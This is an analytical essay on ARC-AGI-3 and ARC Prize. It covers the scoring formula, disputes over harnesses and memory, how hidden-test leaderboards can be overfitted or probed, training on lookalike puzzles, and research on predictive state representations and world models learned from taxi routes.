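The weights add up to 15 and the last column to 2.5, so the game score is 2.5/15, or about 17%. Without squaring, the score would be 4.5/15, or 30%. If only completion counted, it would be 10/15, or 67%. An agent that solves most levels slowly can therefore get a low score on ARC-AGI-3. An agent that completed every level of every game in twice as many moves as the human baseline would score 25%.

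ARC Prize's sources give two different maximum scores for a single level. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of 1.3225. The paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give a maximum of 1.15, or 115%, which the formula above uses. The difference affects only agents that beat the human baseline. Suppose an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels of the example game. It can still score 100% for the game if it takes 11 moves on the last level under the 1.15 maximum, or 16 under the 1.3225 maximum.

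Under either rule, a score of 100% doesn't mean that the agent matched the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize describes it that way. ARC Prize introduced the allowance because, under the old maximum of 100%, a player who beat the baseline easily on every level but one would still score below 100% overall. At the same time, it changed the baseline from the second-best person to the middle one, because a single lucky run could set the old baseline. The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point in total.

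To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* treats the effect on scores as negligible, because a level finished exactly at that limit would have earned (1/5)² = 4%. This is right for the level itself, but levels come in order, so the agent also loses all the later ones. An agent that needed 60 moves to work out level 1 of the example game, then matched the baseline on the other four, would score about 94% without the cut-off and zero with it.

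The human baseline includes the moves that people spent exploring, so an agent can do some exploring without lowering its score. Beyond that, it is best to explore early, because later levels carry more weight. Ten extra moves on level 1 cut that level's score from 100% to 25% and the game's score by 5 points. If the agent learns enough from those moves to finish level 5 in 10 moves rather than 14, it gains 16 points.

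### The first scores and the rule of no harness

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. In a six-level game, completing only the first level, at human speed, earns 1/21, or almost 5%. An agent that did this in about one game in ten and completed nothing else would score about 0.5%.

ARC Prize's first rule for its official leaderboard was that models play without a harness. It gave them no tools and the same short prompt, telling them they were playing a game, their goal was to win, and their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize argued that people arrive at the testing centre without a strategy for these games, and that a score obtained with special software partly measures the intelligence of whoever designed the software.

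Early experiments supported this worry. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses while they had access to only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On the game bp35, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the harness.

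ARC Prize concluded from this that models can perceive the games well enough, and that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. The tr87 result supports the first conclusion, at least for that game. The second is too strong, because the harness did carry over to tr87, which wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked with. It didn't carry over to another new game, so its score on familiar games was a poor guide to its score on any particular new one.

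### Perfect scores on the public games

ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. It has no more skill than the blind replay that passed the MountainCar test. A developer can also adjust a harness until it solves the public games, then report the score without testing the harness on new ones. For these reasons, ARC Prize never puts public scores on its official leaderboard.

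TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that NVIDIA built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The 30.2% is ARC Prize's official score on the semi-private games, while NVIDIA's result is on the public ones, so the two results differ in the games used as well as the harness. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, reached 99.95% on the public games with the same model, by its makers' account. These results show that Opus 5 can win the public games with suitable software, but they are weak evidence of how the same combination would do in a game the software's designers had never seen.

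A gap between public and private scores is also hard to interpret, because ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the private games are significantly harder, but in its later testing policy ARC Prize expects higher scores on the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol's official results, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper better, though one model's results aren't enough to settle the question.

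### OpenAI's objection: forgetting between moves

The "no harness" setting was in fact a very simple harness, because some software has to send the model each frame and pass its move to the game. In July 2026, OpenAI argued that the way this harness handled memory was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol's performance.

OpenAI's models produce private reasoning before they answer, and the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but it had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record held at most about 42 frames. People need about 50 moves for one level of the game vc33, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model reached the end.

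OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI doesn't report how much each change contributed. It defends both by saying that it uses these settings in training and in its own products, so a test without them measures a model under conditions few customers would choose.

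The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's official 30.2%. Like NVIDIA's comparison, this one is unsound because the first figure is from the public games and the second is from the semi-private ones. The official comparison between the two models may also have been unfair. According to the article, ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

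Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument. He still ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but he considered general settings acceptable if every customer could use them. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue", and asked for the settings and costs to be reported clearly.

### Standard and Provider Adapter

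When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. The *Standard* harness is a bare interface, identical for all companies, in which the model decides what to note down for later moves. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the company's own tools for managing memory, which keep the model's reasoning between moves and compact long records. ARC Prize published these results for the semi-private games, with the cost of each run, given here to the nearest $100:

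| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

In the Standard harness, raising the effort from medium to maximum added 24 points and nearly halved the cost, because the model solved games in fewer moves and so made fewer responses. In the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. Astra scored 96.7% there even with reasoning switched off, according to TNW. At that setting there is little private reasoning to keep, so the Provider Adapter's advantage probably comes mostly from a better record of the game so far. The small differences between the Provider Adapter scores are likely to be noise, since ARC Prize runs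 each setting only once and each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points.

The case for the Standard harness is that it gives every company's model the same software, so a higher score can't be due to better software from the provider. The model's notes are also readable, so a tester can check what it knew at each point, whereas the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves is hidden. Choosing what to write down is also part of learning, as Epoch AI argued about the notes in its Earthborne Rangers test.

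But a shared interface puts some models at a disadvantage if companies train them to rely on memory that the interface removes. The human baseline is another reason to use the Provider Adapter, because ARC Prize's testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. A person who forgot them would presumably need many more moves. The Provider Adapter also consists of general features that any customer can use and contains no knowledge of the games, unlike a harness tuned on the public set.

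The Provider Adapter score is thus the better measure of whether a system that people can buy learns these games as efficiently as people do. The Standard score measures how well the model works when it can rely only on its own notes. The wide gap between Astra's two scores suggests that its main difficulty in the Standard harness was remembering what it had worked out, since it did well on the same games once it had a better memory.

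Much of the press coverage mixed scores from the two settings. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As TNW points out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase in about two months.

### Results up to December

Scores hardly moved between the launch and the summer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 then set a record with 1.5%. Scores began to rise steeply in July. The table combines ARC Prize's published scores with December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

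| Model | Date of result or release (2026) | Standard or earlier official setting | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

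Fable 5.2's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. It is presumably the Provider Adapter, given the much lower Standard score. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra is 2 points ahead of Fable 5.2 with the companies' own memory tools (Provider Adapter) and 11 points behind it with plain notes (Standard). The Provider Adapter scores are more useful to a buyer who wants to use a company's model with its usual software, and the Standard scores to someone planning to run several companies' models in one simple program.

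A model can do well on static puzzles and badly on the games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.6% on the games, while Fable 5.2 scored 93.8% and 97.7%. Poor memory management may explain part of these differences, as it did for Sol. But a puzzle presents all its evidence at once, so a model can solve it without being able to collect evidence or keep track of it.

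The private games guard against memorised solutions, but a company could have trained its models on many similar games. ARC Prize tries to limit the effect of such training by testing only general-purpose models, though it can't inspect their training data. The scores therefore show that current models can learn unfamiliar games of this kind efficiently, but not how much of that ability came from training on similar games.

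### Astra's written rules

ARC Prize examined how Astra played as well as its scores, and found that the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's example from s5i5, one of the public games. Astra's notes begin "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", which records the level, the direction a central hub points and the lengths of the game's mechanisms. Astra also noted which control carried out each operation.

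Such notes are a written world model. Once an agent knows what every control does, it can try out many sequences of moves in its reasoning and play only the best one. An agent that doesn't know the rules has to try the sequences in the game, where each move lowers its score. The scoring formula therefore strongly rewards agents for working out the rules early and planning with them. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels.

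Unlike a score alone, the notes are direct evidence that Astra had worked out rules for the game, but they don't show how far this ability extends. Marcus, who has long argued that AI systems need symbolic models of this kind, considers the ability's robustness the key open question. He expects problems in open-ended tasks, where success is harder to check. ARC-AGI-3 games are unusually easy to write down as rules because they have a few controls, 16 colours and a state that changes only when the player moves.

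TNW also cites tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in which Astra scored 61 points on the general Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced. On ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, Astra gained 55 points over GPT-5.6 Sol. Whatever produced that gain did little for the average of the other abilities in the index, some of which improved while others declined.

### What a move costs and what comes free

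An agent that does well on ARC-AGI-3 must also infer the goal. The only clear sign of success is that a level ends, so an agent may win level 1 and still be wrong about why it won. On CoinRun, such a mistake did not lower an agent's score until someone moved the coin. In ARC-AGI-3, later levels change the situation within the test. If the wrong goal then calls for different moves from the right one, an agent that keeps pursuing it wastes moves until it notices, which can show in its score.

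ARC Prize doesn't count tool calls or internal reasoning steps as moves, so an agent that thinks for an hour and then makes ten moves gets the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately. Half of the human attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes, and people had at most 30 minutes. Someone choosing an agent for work where delays matter would need a separate measure of speed.

The score also excludes cost, so a company can improve its score by spending more on reasoning, as long as the reasoning saves moves. ARC Prize reports cost alongside the score. Astra's best Standard run cost about $475 per game, and its 99.9% run about $342. Each human tester received $115 to $140 for trying about nine games, plus $5 per game solved, or roughly $13 to $21 per game, not counting the cost of running the testing centre. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but every Astra run in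 the table above exceeded that.

The test requires little perception or language. Models receive each frame as text, one value per cell, and don't have to recognise objects in a photograph or follow a moving scene. This keeps the focus on learning rules, but it leaves out some of the difficulties that agents had with professional software in GauntletBench. The games also contain no instructions to interpret and nobody to ask, so they don't test whether an agent can find out what someone else wants, which is a large part of much human work.

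ARC Prize intends the number of moves to stand for risk as well, reasoning that an agent that acts less often meets fewer hazards. That works in games where every mistake does about the same harm. In other settings, one reckless action can do more damage than fifty cautious ones. Suppose an agent can test a guess with one move that might destroy something or with five safe ones. If nothing breaks, the single risky move gets a better score on ARC-AGI-3.

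## Reusing a hidden test: the ARC Prize contests

A hidden test can lose value even if nobody sees its answers. ARC Prize has run a contest every year since 2024 in which teams submit programs, learn how well they did on secret puzzles, and try again. Teams made more than 130,000 submissions in the first three years. A team keeps the changes that raised its score, but some of them helped only by luck or because they suited those particular puzzles. Developers can also weaken a test by training on so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones contain little new.

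### The best of many tries

Each private set of ARC-AGI-3 has 55 games. Suppose an agent's score varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard error of its average is then

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{55}} \approx 0.054,$$

or 5.4 percentage points. An agent that would average 50% over an endless supply of such games will score between about 45% and 55% on two sets out of three.

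If a developer tries 100 equally good agents and reports only the best result, that agent will look about 13 points better than it is, because the highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The effect grows slowly with the number of agents, reaching about 21 points with 10,000.

These figures assume that the agents' luck is independent, which is rarely true. All the agents play the same games, and a hard game is usually hard for most of them. This shared difficulty moves all 100 scores up or down together, so it can't lift one agent above the others. If it accounts for three quarters of the variance, the spread specific to each agent is 0.2 rather than 0.4, and the best of the 100 scores is inflated by less than 7 points. Versions of one agent that differ only in a prompt or a setting have even more in common, so choosing the best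 of them inflates the score even less.

Selection can also happen within a single score. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) disclose such a rule in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They first ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games, then reran every game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5 and kept the higher of the two scores. The result was 98.98%. Such a rule can raise a score even when the agent is no better. Suppose an agent scores 100 in half of its runs and 60 in the other half, whatever the game, for an average of 80. If it reruns every game where it scored 60 and the higher score counts, its average rises to 90. Fable 5 may well be better at these games than Opus 4.8, so part of the gain from the reruns is probably real, but the final score doesn't show how much.

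### Learning from the scores

An entrant who combines the information in many scores can gain much more than one who just picks the best submission. For example, if an entrant submits 100 sheets of random answers to a hidden test of 100 yes-or-no questions, the best sheet gets about 62% right. If the entrant then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, the sheets are right about 54% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all the sheets on each question gets about 79% right. The entrant has not read any of the questions and would score about 50% on a new test.

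Blum and Hardt (2015) analyse such attacks in *The Ladder* and propose a leaderboard that resists them. The leaderboard shows an entrant's best score so far and updates it only when a new submission beats it by at least a fixed step. With a step of 5 points, an entrant at 50% who then scores 53% still sees 50%. Most of the random sheets would therefore leave the displayed score unchanged, and the entrant couldn't tell which ones to reverse. The drawback is that honest entrants don't learn about small improvements either.

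Dwork and colleagues (2015) suggest another remedy in *The Reusable Holdout*. Their method compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data:

1. If the two scores are close, the analyst sees only the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the hidden data.
2. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst sees the hidden score with some random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget.
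3. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs new hidden data.

The threshold is noisy too, so an analyst can't work out the hidden score by probing it. In a simulation where the labels were random and no model could really do better than 50%, accuracies measured on an ordinary hold-out set were above 60% after repeated use, while those measured on the reusable version stayed close to 50%.

Neither method suits the ARC puzzles well. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error is at most of the order of $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples. With 15,000 submissions and 120 puzzles, that is about 0.49, ignoring a constant factor, so the guarantee is almost useless. The reusable hold-out works best when the training and hidden data come from the same source, but ARC Prize's public training puzzles are deliberately easier than its hidden ones. For most honest entries,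 the gap between the training and hidden scores would therefore exceed the threshold and use up the budget.

The puzzles are, however, harder to attack than yes-or-no questions, because each answer is a whole grid of coloured cells and a random grid is almost never correct. A score that counts how many of 100 puzzles were solved has only 101 possible values, so it can reveal at most 6.7 bits of information.

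### 2024: one hidden set for everything

The first ARC Prize contest used ARC-AGI-1. Entrants uploaded a program to Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, which ran it without internet access on 100 hidden puzzles. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024*, 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries, and the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%.

Every contest since 2020 had used the same 100 hidden puzzles, and entrants had received roughly 10,000 scores on them. Chollet and colleagues consider this a significant risk of overfitting, because entrants can learn a little about the puzzles from each score. Luck probably explains only a small part of the rise in scores in 2024. On a second hidden set, with its own leaderboard, the best system scored 53.6%, close to the contest's top scores.

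The leading methods also differed from earlier ones, which had mostly searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In *test-time training*, the system makes varied copies of a hidden puzzle's worked examples and briefly trains a language model on them before using it to solve the puzzle. The winning team, the ARChitects, scored 53.5% this way. MindsAI scored 55.5% but couldn't win because it kept its code private. In *program synthesis*, a language model writes many candidate programs, and the system keeps those that reproduce the worked examples. Each approach alone reached about 40%, but the two tended to solve different puzzles, so the top systems combined them.

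ARC Prize also compared scores on the second hidden set with scores on 400 public puzzles, and treated a difference of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting. One system exceeded that limit, scoring 47.5% on the hidden puzzles and 62.8% on the public ones. Sampling error would rarely produce a gap that large, but the two sets may have differed in difficulty, a problem that Chollet and colleagues say ARC-AGI-1 had.

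They found another weakness by looking back at the 2020 contest. The best entry solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one team, always using some form of brute-force search. They concluded that brute force could solve a large part of the test. A program combining all the entries might still have scored less than 49%, because it would also have had to choose which team's answer to submit for each puzzle.

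### 2025: a second set for the final ranking

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize scored entries on 120 hidden puzzles during the contest and on another 120 for the final ranking. Teams could tune their programs to the first set but got no scores on the second until the end. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. Three of the five prize winners also appear in a list of high scores from ARC Prize, presumably the leaderboard shortly before the contest closed.

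| Team | Earlier score | Final private score |
|---|---|---|
| the ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% |

All three scores fell, as we would expect if teams had picked entries that had scored well partly by luck. But three teams are weak evidence, and even Barbadillo's fall of 5.4 points is only about one and a half standard errors for sets of this size. The final puzzles may also have been slightly harder.

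A second set protects the final scores from months of tuning. Chollet and colleagues had written that the change "eliminates the risk of overfitting" to the final set. That is roughly true of tuning, but some risk remains when picking a winner, because if 1,000 teams receive a final score on the same 120 puzzles, the winner is still likely to have been somewhat lucky.

NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with a score of 24.03%. It built on the ARChitects' test-time training and added a large number of artificial puzzles. Its model had only 4 billion weights, and the system cost about $0.20 per puzzle.

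### 2026: from 24% to 91%

A year later, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Three other teams passed 85%, the threshold for the Grand Prize. ARC Prize published the results on December 4. Faisal reports 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries across the year's two contests, on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

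Luck can't explain a rise of 67 points. If a program's true success rate is 24%, its score on 120 puzzles has a standard error of about 4 points, so even the best of 10,000 such programs would typically score below 40%. More computing time doesn't explain the rise either. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), entries in the 2025 contest had 12 hours on four L4 graphics processors to solve 240 puzzles, or 12 processor-minutes per puzzle. At least one leading entry in 2026 did well with the same hardware and time.

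*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes that entry. The entry used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available language model with 176 billion weights, 44 times as many as NVARC's. To fit the model onto the contest's machines, the system removed some parts of the network and stored others at three bits per weight. Several agents then worked on each puzzle separately, writing and testing programs that turn the input grids into the output grids. Another agent, the refiner, inspected their solutions and revised the answers.

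In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agents tested guesses about the rules with short series of moves. They kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which they could still read when earlier moves no longer fitted into the model's context. The system never trained the model's weights on the test games. Frieder attributes the results to many improvements working together.

Its highest scores were 87.22% on the puzzles and 75.56% on the games. Both come from Kaggle's public leaderboard, which shows scores during the contest but uses hidden test material. The 75.56% is higher than the 72.56% with which Tufa Labs won on the private games, so if Frieder's entry was eligible to win, its final score must have been at least 3 points lower than its leaderboard score. A fall of that size is well within the sampling error for 55 games, but it is a reason not to compare one team's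 leaderboard score with another team's final score.

### Practice on lookalikes

Keeping the puzzles secret doesn't prevent a developer from making millions of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles in the same style and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, most hidden puzzles will resemble something the model has practised. It can then solve them without much adapting to new problems, which is the ability the test is meant to measure.

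A model trained like this would still pass an in-distribution test, and its score on new puzzles from the same source would be genuine. The CoinRun agents, too, did well on new levels from the same generator but ran past the coin when someone moved it.

ARC Prize believes that developers of leading models have trained on ARC-like material in this way, whether or not they meant to. Its evidence is a line from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. But the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the benchmark's colours for those digits. Randomly assigning the ten colours to the ten digits, one each, would get both right only one time in 90.

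The colour code is strong evidence that Gemini's training data contained ARC puzzles, but much weaker evidence that Gemini practised on large numbers of generated ones. ARC Prize has published hundreds of puzzles for people to train on, and people who write about them are likely to mention the colours, so a model could learn the code from ordinary web pages. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how much such familiarity raises scores.

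The contest rules allow entrants to train their systems on puzzles that resemble those in the test, and entrants do so openly. By 2024 they could use a published collection of 400,000 artificial puzzles and a program that generates unlimited new versions of the 400 public training puzzles. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, report that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to score 24%.

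### How general is the gain?

Vahdati and colleagues compared 82 approaches and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every type of method. In February 2026, they interpreted this drop as a sign of fundamental limits in combining several rules. By December, four contest entries had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 within the contest's constraints, while the average person in ARC Prize's tests scored 60%. The limits they described were therefore not permanent. But they also warned that higher scores could come from better reasoning or from contamination and tuning to the benchmark, and the 2026 results don't show which.

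The results on the games suggest that a good part of the gain is general. Fields Model and Tufa Labs took the first two places in both contests. The games have no worked examples, so practice on coloured-grid puzzles should help much less with them. If the puzzle scores came only from familiarity with the format, we wouldn't expect the same teams to lead in both. However, the teams may have built quite different systems for the two contests, and good engineering alone could explain why they did well in both.

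Other results suggest that models are fitted to the puzzle format. Inkling 2 Small did well on the puzzles but very badly on the games, though poor memory management may have held it back there. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A model this small can't have absorbed much general knowledge, so it presumably learned mostly from puzzles. If so, specialised practice is enough to beat the 2025 winning score, but far from enough to reach 91%.

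The open models that entrants start from make the question harder to answer. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models, but contest organisers can't check whether the training data included puzzles like these. A team could write an entirely general program and still benefit from the model's earlier training on such puzzles.

An experimenter could get better evidence by changing the format of the hidden puzzles and keeping their rules. The puzzles could use letters instead of digits, or describe each grid as a list of shapes. A solver's score should drop a lot if it relied on the familiar format, but only a little if it had learned to find rules. This test wouldn't detect a model that had practised the underlying rules. To detect one, designers need hidden puzzles whose rules are rare or absent in the public ones, and *ARC-AGI-3* recommends building private sets this way.

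### Holding out everything after a date

Testers can also ask a model to make a discovery that people made only after its training data ended. Epoch AI tried this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which hadn't seen the method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

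Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so we can't tell whether they had become better at inventing methods or had just read about this one. They still didn't fully solve the task, which suggests that knowing about a method isn't enough to get its full benefit. To compare successive models, testers need a new discovery each time.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test with a much earlier cut-off, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Because the cut-off applies to the training data, testers could repeat the experiment with each new learning method without needing a new discovery.

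Such a system would be hard to build in practice. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little to learn from. The developers would have to exclude later editions and notes that mention Einstein's theory. They would also have to phrase the question without giving away the answer, since a request to describe gravity as the curvature of spacetime would supply the most important idea. A single famous discovery is also a very small test. If developers tried 100 systems and announced the one that succeeded, they would again be selecting for luck, with one question instead of 55 games.

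## Predicting the next turn: the taxi-route experiment

The contests above score agents on what they achieve. A tester can also score an agent's predictions, which depend on what the agent remembers of its history. To predict well, the agent needs to remember only what its history implies about the future. If two routes through a familiar maze bring a mouse to the same junction, any sequence of steps from there will have the same results, so the mouse can forget which route it took.

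### A state made of predictions

In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002) turned this idea into a formal method. They define a *test* as a sequence of actions and observations, such as "go north, see an opening, go east, see a wall". The prediction for a test is the probability that the agent will see those observations if it takes those actions. A *predictive state representation* is a list of predictions that determines the prediction for every other test. An agent that keeps this list up to date can discard the history.

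Their example has five positions in a row. The action *float* moves the agent one position left or right with equal probability, except that an outward move at either end leaves it where it is. The action *reset* moves it to the right end. The agent observes 1 if it resets when already at that end, and 0 otherwise.

The histories "reset, float, float" and "float, float, float, reset, float, float" look different, but after either one the agent is at the right-hand end with probability 1/2, one position away with probability 1/4 and two positions away with probability 1/4. Every test therefore has the same probability after both histories, so they lead to the same state.

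Other histories have different futures but agree about the next step:

| Floats since the last reset | Chance that a reset now shows 1 | Chance that a float and then a reset shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

A predictor that did not distinguish one float from two would still predict the next observation correctly, but it could be wrong about the one after. The two predictions in the table are enough to identify the state, but the last ten steps are not, because the last reset may have happened earlier.

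When the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, it updates each prediction by the ordinary rule for conditional probability:

$$P(t \mid hao) = \frac{P(aot \mid h)}{P(ao \mid h)}.$$

Here $h$ is the old history, $hao$ is the history with the new step added, and $aot$ is the test that begins with that step and continues with $t$. The agent can compute both probabilities on the right from its current list. Littman and colleagues prove that an environment described by a model with $n$ hidden states needs a list of at most $n$ tests, even if every other prediction has to be a weighted sum of the predictions for those tests.

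### Whether such states help an agent generalise

Rafols, Ring and colleagues (2005), in *Using Predictive Representations to Improve Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried the idea on a simulated office floor. Their agent could turn left, turn right or step forward, and it sensed only whether a wall was directly ahead. It had to find the quickest way to a goal. The floor had 1,696 combinations of position and direction. The researchers grouped those that gave identical results on every test of up to six actions, which left 497 groups.

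Agents that learned one best action per group improved much faster than an agent that knew its exact position and direction, and they came close to the shortest routes. Agents that used their last few steps as the state learned more slowly, because a six-step record produced 10,660 different histories to learn about. When only 10% of the states were merged at random, over 80% of the agents made no progress. The benefit therefore came from grouping situations with the same future, not just from having fewer situations to learn about.

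This is generalisation within a single building, and the experimenters computed the groups from the simulator, so the agent never had to learn the predictions. The groups can also miss differences in reward. In a cross-shaped room with four identical arms, no test of the agent's wall sensor can distinguish the arms, but an agent that treats them all alike will do worse if the goal is in one of them. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) notes that the original method struggles to model future rewards in general. One remedy is to predict the rewards along with the observations.

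### Learning Manhattan from directions

Language models learn by predicting the next word, without being told what state to track. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether this kind of training produces a coherent world model. They took the pick-up and drop-off points of real New York taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination, the turns as compass directions and an end marker. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next item in these sequences without ever showing them the map.

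The researchers compared three kinds of training route:

- *Shortest paths*: 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between its two points.
- *Noisy shortest paths*: 31 million routes that would be shortest if some streets were longer or shorter, as traffic might make them.
- *Random walks*: 91 million routes that wander from street to street.

On origins and destinations kept out of training, all three models produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path in 97% of cases. The next turn that the models rated most probable was almost always legal. The researchers also fitted a *linear probe*, a simple formula for estimating a fact from a network's internal activity, and it correctly identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases.

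### Same place, different place

However, choosing a legal next move can be very easy. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, regardless of the board's state, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore designed two checks that go beyond the next turn. In the taxi task, a state is an intersection together with a destination. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1%.

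*Compression* measures whether the model treats histories that end in the same state alike. The tester takes two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and compares the continuations the model accepts after each. The same continuations are legal after both, so any difference is an error.

*Distinction* measures whether the model tells apart histories that end in different states. The tester finds the shortest continuations that are legal after the first route but not after the second. *Recall* is the share of these that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. *Precision* is the share of the model's distinctions between the two routes that are real. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that some continuation separates any two different states, but it may be many steps long. In the float and reset example, separating one float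 from two takes two steps.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The next-turn figures, rounded to the nearest per cent, make the models look equally good. The two checks show large differences between them.

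### Detours and impossible streets

The weaknesses also affected driving. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the experimenters replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that kept the destination reachable. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the shortest-path model's share of legal routes fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance it fell to 8%, and with a 50% chance to zero. The model's training routes average just under 40 turns, so only about a third of rides would meet a detour at the 1% setting, and a single detour was apparently enough to make most of those rides fail.

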